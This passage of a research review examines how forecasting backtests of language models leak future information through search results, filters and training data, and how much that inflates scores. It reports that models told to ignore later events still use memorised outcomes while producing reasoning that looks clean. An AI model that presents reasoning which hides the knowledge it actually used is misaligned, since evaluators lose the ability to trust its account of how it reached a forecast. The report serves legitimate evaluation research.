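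A page with an old article can also contain newer material. For the missile question, Google returned a 2016 article whose text contained nothing from after the as-of date, but a list of related stories on the same page mentioned a launch in December 2023.

Sometimes the date on the page is wrong. Another question from November 2021 was whether a new country would join NATO before 2024. One page was marked as last updated in 2020, but its text included Finland's accession in 2023. Checking the page's own date as well as the search engine's would not have caught this. Paleka, Goel and colleagues found a similar case when they searched for Nihon Hidankyo, a Japanese organisation of atomic bomb survivors. A page dated January 2024 mentioned the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which the Nobel committee announced that October.

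A page can also reveal an outcome by omission. For a 2021 question about whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024, Google returned a CNN timeline of the conflict between them from 1951 to 2025. The timeline didn't mention a war, so a reader could infer that the answer was "no".

### How often it happens

For each question, a language model wrote 10 to 20 search queries, and the researchers collected about 100 pages each from Google and DuckDuckGo. The total was 38,879 pages from Google for 393 questions and 34,454 from DuckDuckGo for 389. Then gpt-oss-120b, a freely downloadable OpenAI model, read each page along with the question, the as-of date and the correct answer. It graded the leak from 0 (nothing that would affect a forecast) to 4 (the answer itself). A page that hinted at the answer only by what it didn't mention could score at most 3.

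About a third of the pages contained information from after the as-of date (33.2% for Google and 34.5% for DuckDuckGo). The table shows the share of questions with at least one page at each level.

| Worst leak found for the question | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| At least on the same topic (1 or higher) | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| At least a weak hint (2 or higher) | 94.1% | 96.1% |
| At least strong evidence (3 or higher) | 71.0% | 81.2% |
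| The answer itself (4) | 41.0% | 54.8% |

A more recent as-of date reduces leakage, because pages have had less time to change. On Google, later information appeared on about 46% of pages for questions opened in 2021 and 2022, and on 26.6% for those opened in 2025.

Two people checked the grading on 134 pages. The model matched their grades 76% of the time, counting grades 0 and 1 as the same, and most disagreements were between neighbouring grades. It was fairly good at identifying pages that revealed the answer, with an F1 score of 0.82 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and its maximum is 1).

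That may not be accurate enough to support the 41% figure by itself. A question counts as compromised if even one of its 100 or so pages gets a 4, so rare mistakes add up. If the model wrongly gave a 4 to one page in 200, about 39% of questions with no real leak would appear to have one. A sample of 134 pages is too small to rule out an error rate that low. The audit could also have missed leaks, because the model saw only selected passages of very long pages.

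### What the leaks did to the forecasts

Giving the pages to a forecaster provides better evidence that the leaks were real. El Lahib and colleagues chose 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025 for which Google had returned at least one page with a grade of 4. They asked gpt-oss-120b to forecast each question several times, with different sets of pages.

| Pages given to the model | Average number of pages | Mean Brier score | Median Brier score |
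|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.244 | 0.090 |
| No later information | 73.5 | 0.242 | 0.102 |
| Grades 2 to 4 | 9.6 | 0.128 | 0.023 |
| Grades 3 and 4 | 4.8 | 0.108 | 0.014 |
| Grade 4 only | 2.6 | 0.129 | 0.014 |

With strongly leaking pages, the mean score improved from about 0.24 to 0.108. The median forecast was about 12 percentage points from the outcome, even though the model had been told in its instructions that the question's criteria had not yet been met. The researchers think the grade 3 pages helped the model interpret the others, which would explain why forecasts made with only the grade 4 pages scored slightly worse. With 93 questions and no confidence intervals, that difference could also be chance.

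The clean pages made almost no difference. With ordinary date-filtered search, this backtest could have made the model look good at research, when all of the measurable benefit came from leaks. Legitimate research can still help, as it did for the best agent in the FABench backtest. The model in this experiment was weaker and received dozens of pages at once instead of choosing what to read next. Removing every page with later information may also have removed some of the most useful sources, such as regularly updated databases.

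The same model, gpt-oss-120b, graded the pages for leaks and made the forecasts, which El Lahib and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. A leak too subtle for the model to notice as a judge probably didn't help it as a forecaster either, but a stronger model might find answers in the pages labelled clean.

The judge also had the correct answer, so it could have wrongly labeled an old article as a leak because the article pointed in the right direction. Such an article would improve the forecast without containing any later information, which could make the effect of leakage look larger than it was. The 93 questions had only about 240 pages with a grade of 4, so people could check them all by hand.

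### Rankings learned from later events

A genuinely old page can still leak information about later events if those events caused the search engine to show it. Paleka, Goel and colleagues searched Google for "jan 6" and limited the results to pages from before 2020. One of the top results explained how the Electoral College works, although the date became strongly associated with US politics only after the attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021. When they searched for "wuhan" with a cutoff of December 2018, the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became internationally known during the Covid-19 pandemic.

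A date filter restricts which pages Google shows, but Google still ranks them with its current software, which has learned from years of later searches and links. In a backtest set in 2018, the order of the results could therefore give a forecaster a useful hint about the risk of a pandemic. Paleka, Goel and colleagues present searches like this as suggestive examples and didn't measure the effect on forecasts. The audit by El Lahib and colleagues couldn't detect this kind of leak, because a page with no later information gets a 0 even if later events moved it to the top of the results.

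Even an archive of pages saved before the event may not prevent leaks. El Lahib and colleagues point out that FutureSearch's first backtest returned only saved pages but used live Google searches to rank them. Paleka, Goel and colleagues suggest ranking pages with a simple formula based on how often the search terms appear, or with language software from before the as-of date. Either would probably worsen the search results, so the forecaster might score lower than it would in real use.

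### Filters that read the pages

A frozen archive limits a forecaster to the pages that someone thought to save, so several groups have tried to make live search safe instead. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, describes a system called the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster, which updates a written summary of the evidence and a probability after each search. Its backtest has four layers of protection:

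- The search engine, Brave, applies a date filter.
- A second language model reads the results and removes those with later information.
- Tools that fetch data series stop at the as-of date.
- The system blocks sites that might show how the question resolved.

Murphy acknowledges that the third layer has a gap, because the publishers of a data series may have since revised the old figures. Paleka, Goel and colleagues mention that in 2002 Enron drastically changed its reported earnings for 1998 to 2001, and that many databases no longer have the original numbers.

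To check the second layer, Murphy had another company's model review 2,272 search results. It found later information in 341 (15%), all of which had passed Brave's date filter. The second layer had removed 320 of these, so 21 of the roughly 1,375 results that the forecaster saw (1.5%) contained leaks. No person checked these findings, and Murphy gives examples of mistakes by both models.

People checked the leak audit in *OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026), a backtest of 300 multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions that resolved between March and September 2026. The backtest allows live searches for material dated up to the day before resolution. A language model, which is not given the question or the answer, then removes any result that mentions a later event. The researchers randomly sampled 10,000 of the remaining results, and another model flagged leaks in 137 of them (1.37%).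 People confirmed all 137 and found no leaks in 1,000 of the others. Up to about 0.3% of those others could still contain leaks, so the true overall rate could be around 1.7%.

Ma and colleagues also measured the effect of the extra filter. Four models answered the questions without search, with search using both filters, and with search using only the date filter. Scores run from 0 to 100, and random guessing would score about 34.

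| Model | No search | Date filter and content filter | Date filter only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 45 | 56 | 72 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 41 | 58 | 73 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 42 | 61 | 73 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 41 | 59 | 72 |

Filtered search improved every model's score by at least ten points, so clean evidence helped. Removing the content filter added another 13 to 16 points. In the main benchmark, the best of 27 model configurations scored only 11 points above the worst. Comparing one model's date-filtered score with another's fully filtered score could therefore easily produce the wrong ranking.

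Neither filter can help if the outcome becomes public before the official resolution date. OracleProto asked for the top three drivers in the 2026 Monaco Grand Prix, with a resolution date of June 8 and searches allowed up to June 7. A report published on June 7 named all three drivers. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex found the report at one reasoning setting and was right in all three attempts. At another setting, it answered without searching and got every driver wrong.

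### From one result to a whole question

Even a leak rate of 1.4% matters when a forecasting agent can read dozens of results for each question. If it reads fifty, and each independently has a 1.4% chance of containing later information, the chance that none does is 0.986⁵⁰, or about 49%. The agent would therefore see at least one leak on about half of its questions. In the experiment with four models, agents usually had only six to eight filtered results per attempt, so the same calculation gives around a 10% chance of seeing at least one leak.

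Leaks are unlikely to be independent. Many pages about a widely covered event will have later updates, while pages about an obscure event may have none. Murphy's audit shows some clustering. Its 21 leaks affected 14 of the 76 questions that used web search, compared with about 18 if they had fallen at random. Clustering concentrates the leaks in fewer questions but doesn't change the average, which is still 0.7 leaks per question for an agent that reads fifty results.

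Most leaks don't reveal the answer. On the 93 questions that El Lahib and colleagues used for forecasting, roughly a quarter of the pages had later information, but only about a tenth of those stated the outcome. If the same were true of leaks that get past a filter, an agent reading fifty results would see the answer on about 7% of questions. This estimate is rough because all 93 questions had at least one such page, and a filter may be better at catching plain statements of the outcome than subtle hints.

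### How filtering distorts the evidence

Stricter filters leak less, but they also remove evidence that the forecaster could have used at the time. Murphy's filter removed 897 results, and the reviewing model classified 577 of them as clean. In Ma and colleagues' comparison, the content filter kept 40% to 43% of the results. Its instructions were to remove any result that mentioned a scheduled event or speculation about a date after the as-of date, and to remove a result if in doubt. In one case it wrongly classified a page from September 2025 as later than April 2026 and removed it.

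This could be especially damaging for long-range questions, because much of the evidence about the next ten years consists of schedules, plans and projections. For the ministry's question, a filter like this could remove a 2026 report on the risk of pandemics up to 2036, which is one of the first things a good forecaster would want to read.

Chai and colleagues' Agentic Time Machine uses language models that are given the correct answer to filter live search results and web pages. This filtering reduced the scores of five models by 25 to 37 points on a 100-point scale. In a check of 150 searches and 150 page visits, the filters missed 2 of 67 leaks and blocked 18 safe results. One of the missed leaks was a box-office report, falsely dated 2019, that named the film the agent was supposed to predict.

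Giving a filter the answer helps it find leaks, but it can also bias the evidence against the truth. One question asked whether *Bugonia* would get an Oscar nomination for Best Picture. Two days before the announcement, *Variety* published its predictions, which included the film. The filter blocked the article because it strongly implied the correct answer. If the film hadn't been nominated, the same article would have pointed to the wrong answer, and the filter would have been less likely to block it. Filtering this way would make a forecaster that sensibly relies on expert predictions look worse than it is.

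Chai and colleagues argue that this caution is justified because a leaked answer makes the test worthless, whereas an agent that loses one source can usually find another. In the *Bugonia* case, the agent found similar predictions elsewhere. But when the filter blocks a page, the agent sees a message that access is restricted, and an agent that learned what this message meant could treat it as a clue. Ma and colleagues avoid both problems by hiding the question and answer from the filter and removing blocked results without showing the agent that anything was removed.

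Filtering can also make a forecaster look better than it is. Paleka, Goel and colleagues consider an article that pointed to the wrong outcome and was corrected after the event. A forecaster working before the event might have believed the original version. In the backtest, the filter removes the corrected article, so the forecaster never sees the misleading version.

Comparing filtered backtests with live results is one way to check whether these distortions matter. Chai and colleagues report a correlation of 0.92 between their backtest scores and scores from one week of FutureX, a live benchmark. The 11 data points behind this correlation come from only five systems, four of which were built on the same GPT-5.4 model. The correlation suggests that the filters preserve large differences between systems, but five systems are too few to show whether the filters also preserve small ones.

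## How outcomes leak through training data

A forecasting model with no web access may still have learned the outcome of a past event in training. Suppose an evaluator tells a model that today is January 1, 2023, and asks whether a new country will join NATO this year. Finland joined that April. Text from 2024 mentions this many times, and filtering search results can't remove what a model learned from that text.

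### Learning an outcome without seeing the question

During training, a language model learns to predict the next word of a text by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters. News reports about Finland's accession, encyclopedia pages and passing remarks in articles about Sweden all shift the parameters so that the model is more likely to produce text in which Finland is a member. The model can learn the outcome this way without seeing the forecast question, so keeping the questions secret, which often protects an ordinary test, doesn't help once newspapers have printed the answers.

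Later text can also change how a model reads earlier text. *The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) gives the example of an article about the housing market in 2007. A model trained only on text up to that year might describe the article as optimistic, while one that has also read about the 2008 financial crisis might call it negative. The second model's forecasts for banks would probably be better than anyone could have managed at the time, even if the model recalled no particular bank failure and the article contained nothing from after 2007. The paper also cites earlier research in which Llama models mentioned Covid-19 when describing the risks that companies faced before the pandemic.

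Developers follow the main stage of training with post-training, which trains the model further on example answers and people's ratings. Paleka, Goel and colleagues point out that a stated cutoff may apply only to the main stage, so ratings collected later could carry a little information about more recent events. Lopez-Lira and colleagues see no evidence that post-training extends what a model knows. Neither group measured the effect, so an evaluator can't assume it is zero.

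The system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before each conversation, can also contain information from after the model's training cutoff. In 2025, when Anthropic's Claude app used a model with a cutoff of November 2024, the app's system prompt reportedly included the news that Donald Trump had become president on January 20, 2025. Anyone who ran a backtest through the app would have given the model that news.

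### Why published cutoffs are approximate

OpenAI gives October 2023 as the training cutoff for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. When Paleka, Goel and colleagues asked this model when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, it replied that there was no public record of a meeting. When they added a system prompt saying that its knowledge cutoff was November 2023 and asked again, it correctly answered that the two had met in San Francisco on November 15. The meeting wasn't announced until November 8, after the cutoff OpenAI gives.

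Paleka, Goel and colleagues doubt their own example. Newspapers were already discussing a possible visit in October, and the model could have predicted the most likely date. But its answer changed when it was told a different cutoff, so questioning a model is a poor way to find its knowledge cutoff.

Some developers, including Mistral, don't publish a training cutoff. Others publish one that outsiders can't verify, as Kong, Lee and colleagues complain in *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026). They reviewed 164 papers on language models in finance and found that only 26.8% acknowledged the risk of using information from after the as-of date.

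A model's release date is a safer bound than its stated training cutoff. Most developers don't change the parameters of a numbered version after releasing it, so those parameters can't contain information about later events. The evaluator still has to check for an updated system prompt. Paleka, Goel and colleagues also suggest leaving a few months between the stated cutoff and the first question, but for a model released soon after its cutoff, this gives about the same starting date as using the release date.

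### The shrinking supply of clean questions

Paleka, Goel and colleagues found in 2025 that the time between a model's training cutoff and the day of the test was shrinking, because developers were releasing models sooner after their cutoffs and replacing them sooner after release.

Comparing several models narrows the window further, because every question must come after the latest cutoff among them. Adding one new model can remove months of questions for all the others. The remaining questions also have short horizons. In October 2026, a clean backtest of a model with a cutoff at the end of May can cover forecasts up to about four months ahead, far short of the ministry's ten years. Paleka, Goel and colleagues warn that backtesting may become impossible if developers start updating their models continuously.

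FutureSearch's backtest BTF-3 ran into this problem. Its as-of dates are in late April and May 2026, and Claude Opus 5, the model behind the most accurate of the nine agents, has a reported cutoff in May. Using the model's release date as the bound on its training data would have ruled out most or all of the questions. FutureSearch instead tested Opus 5 for leakage by probing what it could recall, looking for patterns in its scores over time and by likely exposure, and auditing its reasoning. FutureSearch found no contamination but still describes Opus 5's result as more provisional than the other agents' results.

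That caution seems right, since a model may have learned an outcome and still not produce it in response to a particular prompt. Lopez-Lira and colleagues make the general point that a memory test can prove that a model has learned something but can't prove that it hasn't. The doubt also affects FutureSearch's finding that consistent agents forecast better, because that finding rests partly on Opus 5's score.

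### Telling a model to forget

Many backtests instruct the model to ignore what it learned after the as-of date. If models followed this instruction, evaluators could use decades of old questions. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do, using nine models and about 470 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus tournaments.

The researchers divided the questions into two groups. About 200 resolved before April 2024, the earliest training cutoff among the models, so every model had probably seen the outcomes. The other 276 or so resolved after January 2025, the latest cutoff, so no model should have seen them. Each model answered in four ways: with or without an instruction to use only what was known before January 1, 2023, and with or without writing out its reasoning first. The researchers ran each version three times and averaged the forecasts.

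If the instruction made a model truly ignorant, the model should do about as well on the older questions as on the newer ones. Without the instruction, the models did far better on the older questions. The instruction closed 48% of the gap in Brier scores.

The gap could also arise if the newer questions were harder, so Li and colleagues scored the Metaculus community's forecasts from the first two weeks of each question. People did almost equally well on both sets, scoring 0.232 on the older questions and 0.243 on the newer ones (lower is better). The models averaged about 0.11 on the older questions and 0.24 on the newer ones. These averages seem to come from the version without the instruction, because the gaps with the instruction were considerably smaller than 0.13.

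The instruction closed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suggest that knowledge of widely reported events such as elections is harder to suppress because those events appear so often in the training data. If so, the instruction would be less useful to a ministry, since the events that matter most to governments also tend to get the most coverage.

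The researchers also compared two models on the same questions from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, which may have seen the outcomes, scored 0.136, better than the 0.204 scored by GPT-5.1, which has a cutoff of September 2024. On questions that resolved after both cutoffs, DeepSeek was slightly worse than GPT-5.1, at about 0.23 to 0.21, so its lead on the 2024 questions probably didn't come from greater skill. Each model's score also jumped at its own cutoff, by about 0.13 for GPT-5.1 and 0.17 for DeepSeek. If the questions had suddenly become harder, both jumps should have come at the same time.

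This is good evidence that later information helped, although it comes from one pair of models and doesn't show how much of the improvement came from memorized outcomes. DeepSeek's training data also included more information about the weeks before each event, which would have improved its forecasts even where the data didn't contain the result. The paper gives DeepSeek's cutoff as December 2024 in one place and January 2025 in another, which shows how hard these dates are to determine.

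### Why the reasoning looks clean

Evaluators can sometimes tell from a model's reasoning that it used knowledge of events after the forecast date. On the NATO question, Gemini 2.5 Flash was supposed to forecast as of January 1, 2023, but it gave a probability of 100% on the grounds that the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments had ratified the new member's accession.

Cases this obvious were rare. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o check the models' reasoning for contradictions and for references to anything after the as-of date. Almost all the reasoning passed, yet the gap between older and newer questions remained. The table shows the results for models instructed to ignore later events.

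| Models | Gap when answering directly | Gap when reasoning first | Reasoning with no later information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three reasoning models | 0.086 | 0.097 | 98.8% |
| Six other models | 0.064 | 0.067 | 98.2% |

Reasoning models, which are trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering, had the larger gap and slightly cleaner reasoning. Li and colleagues think this training rewards both correct answers and reasoning that appears to follow instructions, so a model learns to build an acceptable argument for an answer it already has. That is possible, but the study didn't test it. The gap may be larger because the three reasoning models remember more than the other six, two of which are fairly small. The difference in clean reasoning, 0.6 percentage points, is also too small to be strong evidence.

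A second example shows what the audit can miss. Li and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by January 1, 2024. Its response said that ceasefires within a year are fairly rare, gave 10–20% as a rough starting point, and ended with a forecast of 4%. There was no ceasefire. Nothing in this reasoning comes from after the as-of date, and a sensible person might have said 4% too. But a model trained on data that revealed the outcome could have produced the same argument, with that data affecting only the choice of comparison and the reduction from 10–20% to 4%.

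Careful reasoning can support a wide range of probabilities, so a model can reach a memorized answer without making a visible mistake. Li and colleagues therefore recommend looking for leakage in the scores rather than in the reasoning.

### Why the ignorant forecast can't be recovered

Economic statistics make it easy to test a model's memory, because the answers are exact numbers. Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o the name of a statistic and a date and asked for the value. For US unemployment between January 1990 and September 2023, its average error was 0.03 percentage points, and for economic growth it was 0.15 points. For dates after the model's cutoff, these errors rose to 0.26 and 0.95 points. GPT-4o could also date sets of front-page headlines from *The Wall Street Journal* almost perfectly.

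They then told the model to ignore everything after 2010 and asked whether growth in each quarter would exceed 2.5%, a threshold that about half of the quarters pass. The model was right 97.6% of the time before 2010 and 98.0% of the time afterwards. No economist can forecast growth that well, so the 98.0% is enough to show that the instruction failed. After the model's real cutoff, its accuracy was only 40%, but that figure appears to come from just five quarters, which is too few to measure how well the model forecasts.

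An evaluator runs a backtest to learn what a model would have forecast if its training had stopped on the as-of date. Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that evaluators can't infer this from the answers of a model that has seen the outcome. The model may have reached a right answer by forecasting well or by remembering the outcome, and a wrong answer may be a forecasting error or an imitation of what people believed at the time.

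The same holds for probabilities. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, genuine forecasts on the newer questions had an average score of about 0.24. A model that remembered every outcome could get the same score on the older questions by always assigning a probability of 51% to the actual outcome. So even if an instruction had closed the whole gap, that wouldn't have proved the model was forecasting. Some of the 48% that the instruction did close may reflect models giving less confident answers despite remembering the outcomes.

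This argument concerns what the answers prove without further assumptions. Researchers can still estimate the average effect of leakage by comparing models that have and haven't seen the same outcomes. But they can't use that average to recover an individual forecast. For example, an evaluator who knows that leakage typically makes a model's scores 0.07 too good still doesn't know what the model would have forecast about Ukraine without it.

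Some researchers run their main test on events from before the cutoff and use a few later ones to check that the accuracy holds up. Lopez-Lira and colleagues warn that this check is too weak. If memory raises a model's accuracy from 70% to 80%, accuracy should fall back to 70% on later questions. But with only 50 of them, luck alone typically moves the result by more than six percentage points, so the drop could easily go unnoticed. If there are enough later questions to be informative, they should be the main test.

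### Hiding names and dates

Another approach is to remove the details that would let a model recognize an event. Lopez-Lira and colleagues tested an existing method that replaces companies, people, places, dates and numbers with labels. They applied it to earnings calls, in which company executives discuss their results with investors. One call was left with only details such as production bottlenecks, a large overseas order and a network of retail shops, but GPT-4o still identified the furniture company Ethan Allen and the first quarter of 2018. The model identified the company in every call from Apple, Meta and Microsoft, and for Apple it also got the quarter and year right 93.2% of the time.

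Masking has failed if the model can name the company, and it may have failed even if the model can't, because the model might recognize the industry or the state of the economy and remember what happened. Lopez-Lira and colleagues therefore set two conditions for valid masking. Knowledge of later events must make no difference to the masked task, and the model must still do better than a simple baseline. Without the second condition, a poor score could just mean that the masking removed the evidence a forecaster needs.

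Masking may suit some narrow tasks. Lopez-Lira and colleagues mention an earlier study in which a model's forecasts from news headlines within its training period were better when the headlines were anonymized. The model's general associations with well-known companies seem to have hurt its forecasts more than its memory helped them.

Forecast questions about politics are much harder to mask. Masking a question such as "Will country A and country B agree a ceasefire by the end of the year?" works only if the model can't guess the countries, and then the model can do little more than give the average ceasefire rate for all wars. Almost everything a good analyst would use, such as the leaders, the front line and the state of the negotiations, would also identify the war. A score on the masked question would therefore measure how well the model knows general rates, which is only part of forecasting.

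### Removing the memory

Developers can also train a model to forget certain facts by adjusting its parameters until it no longer produces them. Lopez-Lira and colleagues extend their argument to this case, since a model that has lost a fact looks the same from the outside as one trained not to output it. Telling them apart would require examining the parameters, which outsiders can't do with most leading models.

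Any method that suppresses memories while the model is answering would face the same difficulty, for example one that interferes with the model's internal calculations or lowers the probability of words that reveal the outcome. Blocking the word "Finland" wouldn't stop a model from giving a high probability to NATO expansion. Li and colleagues tested only instructions and leave open whether changing the model's parameters could work better. An evaluator could use their test to check whether such a method eliminates the gap between older and newer questions. Eliminating the gap would be necessary for success but, as the 51% example shows, not sufficient.

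### Models trained only on old text

The cleanest solution is to train a model on nothing written after the as-of date. Researchers have built several such models, mostly to study finance and history. *NoLBERT*, a small one from 2025, was trained only on text from 1976 to 1995, partly because the meanings of words change. "Running a program" once meant organizing an event, and later meant executing computer code.

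Three other projects each provide a series of models with yearly training cutoffs. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) introduced ChronoGPT-Instruct, whose earliest version was trained only on text up to 1999. Yan, Tang and colleagues trained twelve models from scratch for *DatedGPT* (2026). Kelly, Schwab and colleagues describe a larger series, PIT-4B, in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026). Levine, Duvenaud and Radford presented talkie, a model with a cutoff at the end of 1930, in *Introducing talkie* (2026).

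Yan and colleagues measured the test results in the table using the 2024 versions. The first test checks whether a model follows precise instructions, such as a length limit. The second, MMLU, is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Parameters | Training text ends | What it can do | Instructions followed | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChronoGPT-Instruct | 1.5 billion | Each year from 1999 to 2024 | Answer short prompts | 19% | 25% |
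| DatedGPT | 1.3 billion | Each year from 2013 to 2024 | Judge whether a headline is good or bad for a share price | 35% | 24% |
| PIT-4B | 4 billion | Each year from 2013 to 2024 | Turn news into signals for trading shares | 19% | 23% |
| talkie | 13 billion | End of 1930 | Hold a conversation from the viewpoint of its time | Not tested | Not tested |

None of the three models tested on MMLU did better than guessing. Kelly and colleagues argue that avoiding later text reduces performance "very little", but their comparison is with other small models. Across seven tests of common sense and language, PIT-4B averaged 58.1%, compared with 69.2% for Google's Gemma 3 model of about the same size. On a set of difficult science questions, PIT-4B scored 35.1% and Gemma scored 54.9%. The gap may well shrink with more training, as Kelly and colleagues expect, but a dated model that matched Gemma would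 still be far behind the models that lead forecasting benchmarks.

PIT-4B can also process only 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, or roughly 1,500 words. That is too few for one long news article, let alone the dozens of pages that FutureSearch's agents read for each question. Retraining a leading model for every as-of date would remove these limits but would be enormously expensive. Even the small DatedGPT models each took about 2,000 hours of processor time.

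Talkie is larger, but its training data contains much less about the modern world. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, its answers express doubt that there will be a second world war and describe 2026 as a world of steamships and railways. It was trained on 260 billion tokens of books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions. Its developers measured how surprising short descriptions of historical events are to the model. Surprise rises for events after 1930, especially those in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levels off. This suggests that the cutoff works, but the test doesn't produce probability forecasts, and Levine and colleagues say they have yet to develop fuller tests of forecasting.

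Keeping later material out of training text takes care. Yan and colleagues sorted web pages by the date a program copied them, so a page in the 2015 set may be much older than 2015 but can't be newer. They couldn't use ordinary example conversations for post-training, because modern writers or models had produced the answers. Instead, they had a current model turn each year's documents into questions and answers, using only the document's words and common connecting words. A current model also chose which documents to use, and its choices could slightly reflect later events, as a search engine's rankings do. Historical texts can also contain later additions. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) mentions a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 that still produces the phrase "Digitized by Google".

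A model trained only on text from before a given date also needs search software trained with the same cutoff, because rankings learned from later text can bring back the bias. *Point-in-Time Encoders for Earnings Calls* (2026) describes a search program with a separate version for each year from 2010 to 2024. Ye and colleagues likewise treat dated models and frozen archives as complementary, since dated models prevent leaks through memory and frozen archives prevent leaks through search.

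Even a perfect dated model would be a different forecaster from the one the ministry uses. If DatedGPT's 2013 version did badly on questions about 2023, the ministry would learn something about that small model, but not whether to trust its own model's 30% forecast for a pandemic. Yan and colleagues say they don't intend their models to replace leading commercial ones.

Dated models are more useful for comparison because they show how well a model can do with no memory of the outcome. In *Reading or Remembering?* (2026), Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar gave models only a date and asked about economic growth at that time. They measured how often a model ranked a randomly chosen period of strong growth above one of weak growth, which random guessing would do 50% of the time. Dated models that couldn't have known the answers scored up to 64%, using only general expectations about different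 dates and eras. Treating any score above 50% as memory would therefore wrongly flag these models. Most modern models still did better than the dated ones on the same questions, and that gap is much stronger evidence that they remembered the outcomes.

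## How much leakage inflates a backtest score

Knowing that a model remembers some outcomes doesn't tell an evaluator how much that memory improved its score. A model with a Brier score of 0.15 might have scored 0.16 without leakage, or 0.25. Evaluators usually compare the model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff, and attribute worse scores after the cutoff to leakage. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) showed that a model can score worse after the cutoff even if it hasn't seen any of the outcomes.

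### Clean models that fail the check

Zhang and Stadie tested five flagship models on ForecastBench questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's stated cutoff. If the cutoffs are right, none of the outcomes could have been in the training data. The researchers split each model's questions at the median resolution date and compared the earlier half with the later half. To allow for differences in difficulty, they measured the difference between each model's Brier score and the crowd's on the same question.

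GPT-5, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi-K2.6 all did significantly better on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061. An evaluator who saw only these numbers would have wrongly concluded that there was leakage in four of the five models. These differences are about ten times the gap between the two best systems on FutureSearch's BTF-3 backtest.

The likely cause is recency, a model's legitimate advantage on questions close to its training cutoff. A model whose training data ends in December 2025 may know the candidates in a by-election the following February and have read some early polls. For a by-election in October, it may not know who is standing. This advantage fades after the cutoff, and leakage stops at the cutoff, so comparing scores from before and after it measures both effects together.

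The fifth model, MiniMax-M3, had a gap of only 0.017, which could be due to chance. Its cutoff was the latest, so its clean questions covered only March to July 2026. When Zhang and Stadie limited all five models to those months, all the gaps were between 0.001 and 0.017. The size of the gap therefore seems to depend on how long a period the questions cover. The mix of questions or the quality of the crowd's forecasts could also have changed over the longer periods, so recency may not be the whole explanation. Either way, the check indicated leakage where there was none.

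### Why more questions don't help

Zhang and Stadie also proved that scores alone can never reveal how much leakage inflated a backtest. Let m(x, g) be the average Brier loss on questions of difficulty x that resolve g days after the cutoff, so that g is negative for questions the model may have seen resolved. Let m₀(x, g) be the honest loss, which the same model would have had using only legitimate information. The difference is the leakage, L:

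m(x, g) = m₀(x, g) − L(x, g), where L ≥ 0 if g < 0, and L = 0 if g ≥ 0.

The inflation B is the average of L over the questions from before the cutoff. The theorem states that, without further assumptions, B can take any value in the range

0 ≤ B ≤ E[1 − m | G < 0],

and every value in the range fits the data equally well. The upper limit is the average distance between the observed loss and 1, the worst possible Brier score.

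To prove this, suppose that the honest loss was m + t(1 − m) before the cutoff and m after it, where t is any number from 0 to 1. The loss before the cutoff lies between m and 1, so it is a possible Brier loss, and the leakage it implies, t(1 − m), is never negative. The evaluator observes the same scores for every t, but the inflation rises from zero at t = 0 to the upper limit at t = 1. More questions would improve the estimate of m but give no information about t.

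When Li and colleagues instructed models to ignore later events, the models averaged about 0.11 on questions from before their cutoffs. Under the theorem, inflation could be anywhere from 0 to 0.89. The top of that range is absurd, because a model without leaked information would have to be certain and wrong every time. If we assume that it would do no worse than someone who always says 50%, the range shrinks to between 0 and 0.14. But this assumption doesn't come from the scores, and even the smaller range is far wider than the differences between leading models.

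Similar scores before and after a cutoff don't show that a backtest is free of leakage. If the older questions were harder for the model, leakage could have raised its scores on them enough to hide the difference. So FutureSearch couldn't have ruled out leakage just by looking for patterns in Claude Opus 5's scores. Its recall probes were more useful because they drew on information from outside the scores.

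### What one leaked question is worth

To work out where leakage does the most damage, Zhang and Stadie assumed that it pulls a forecast part of the way from the honest probability h towards the outcome Y, which is 1 or 0. If w is the fraction of the distance covered, the forecast becomes

P = (1 − w)h + wY.

The remaining error is P − Y = (1 − w)(h − Y), so the Brier loss is (1 − w)² times the honest loss. Writing b₀ for the honest loss (h − Y)², the inflation on the question is

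b₀ − (1 − w)²b₀ = b₀ × w(2 − w).

Suppose a model would forecast 30% without leakage, and the event happens. Its squared error would be 0.49. If leakage moves the forecast halfway to the outcome, to 65%, the squared error falls by three quarters, to 0.1225.

| Fraction of the way to the outcome (w) | Forecast | Brier loss | Share of the honest loss removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0.490 | 0% |
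| 0.1 | 37% | 0.397 | 19% |
| 0.3 | 51% | 0.240 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 0.1225 | 75% |
| 1 | 100% | 0 | 100% |

If the honest forecast on an easy question is 95% and the event happens, the honest loss is 0.0025, so even perfect memory of the outcome can't improve the score by more than that. With w = 0.5, the improvement is 0.0019, compared with 0.3675 on the harder question.

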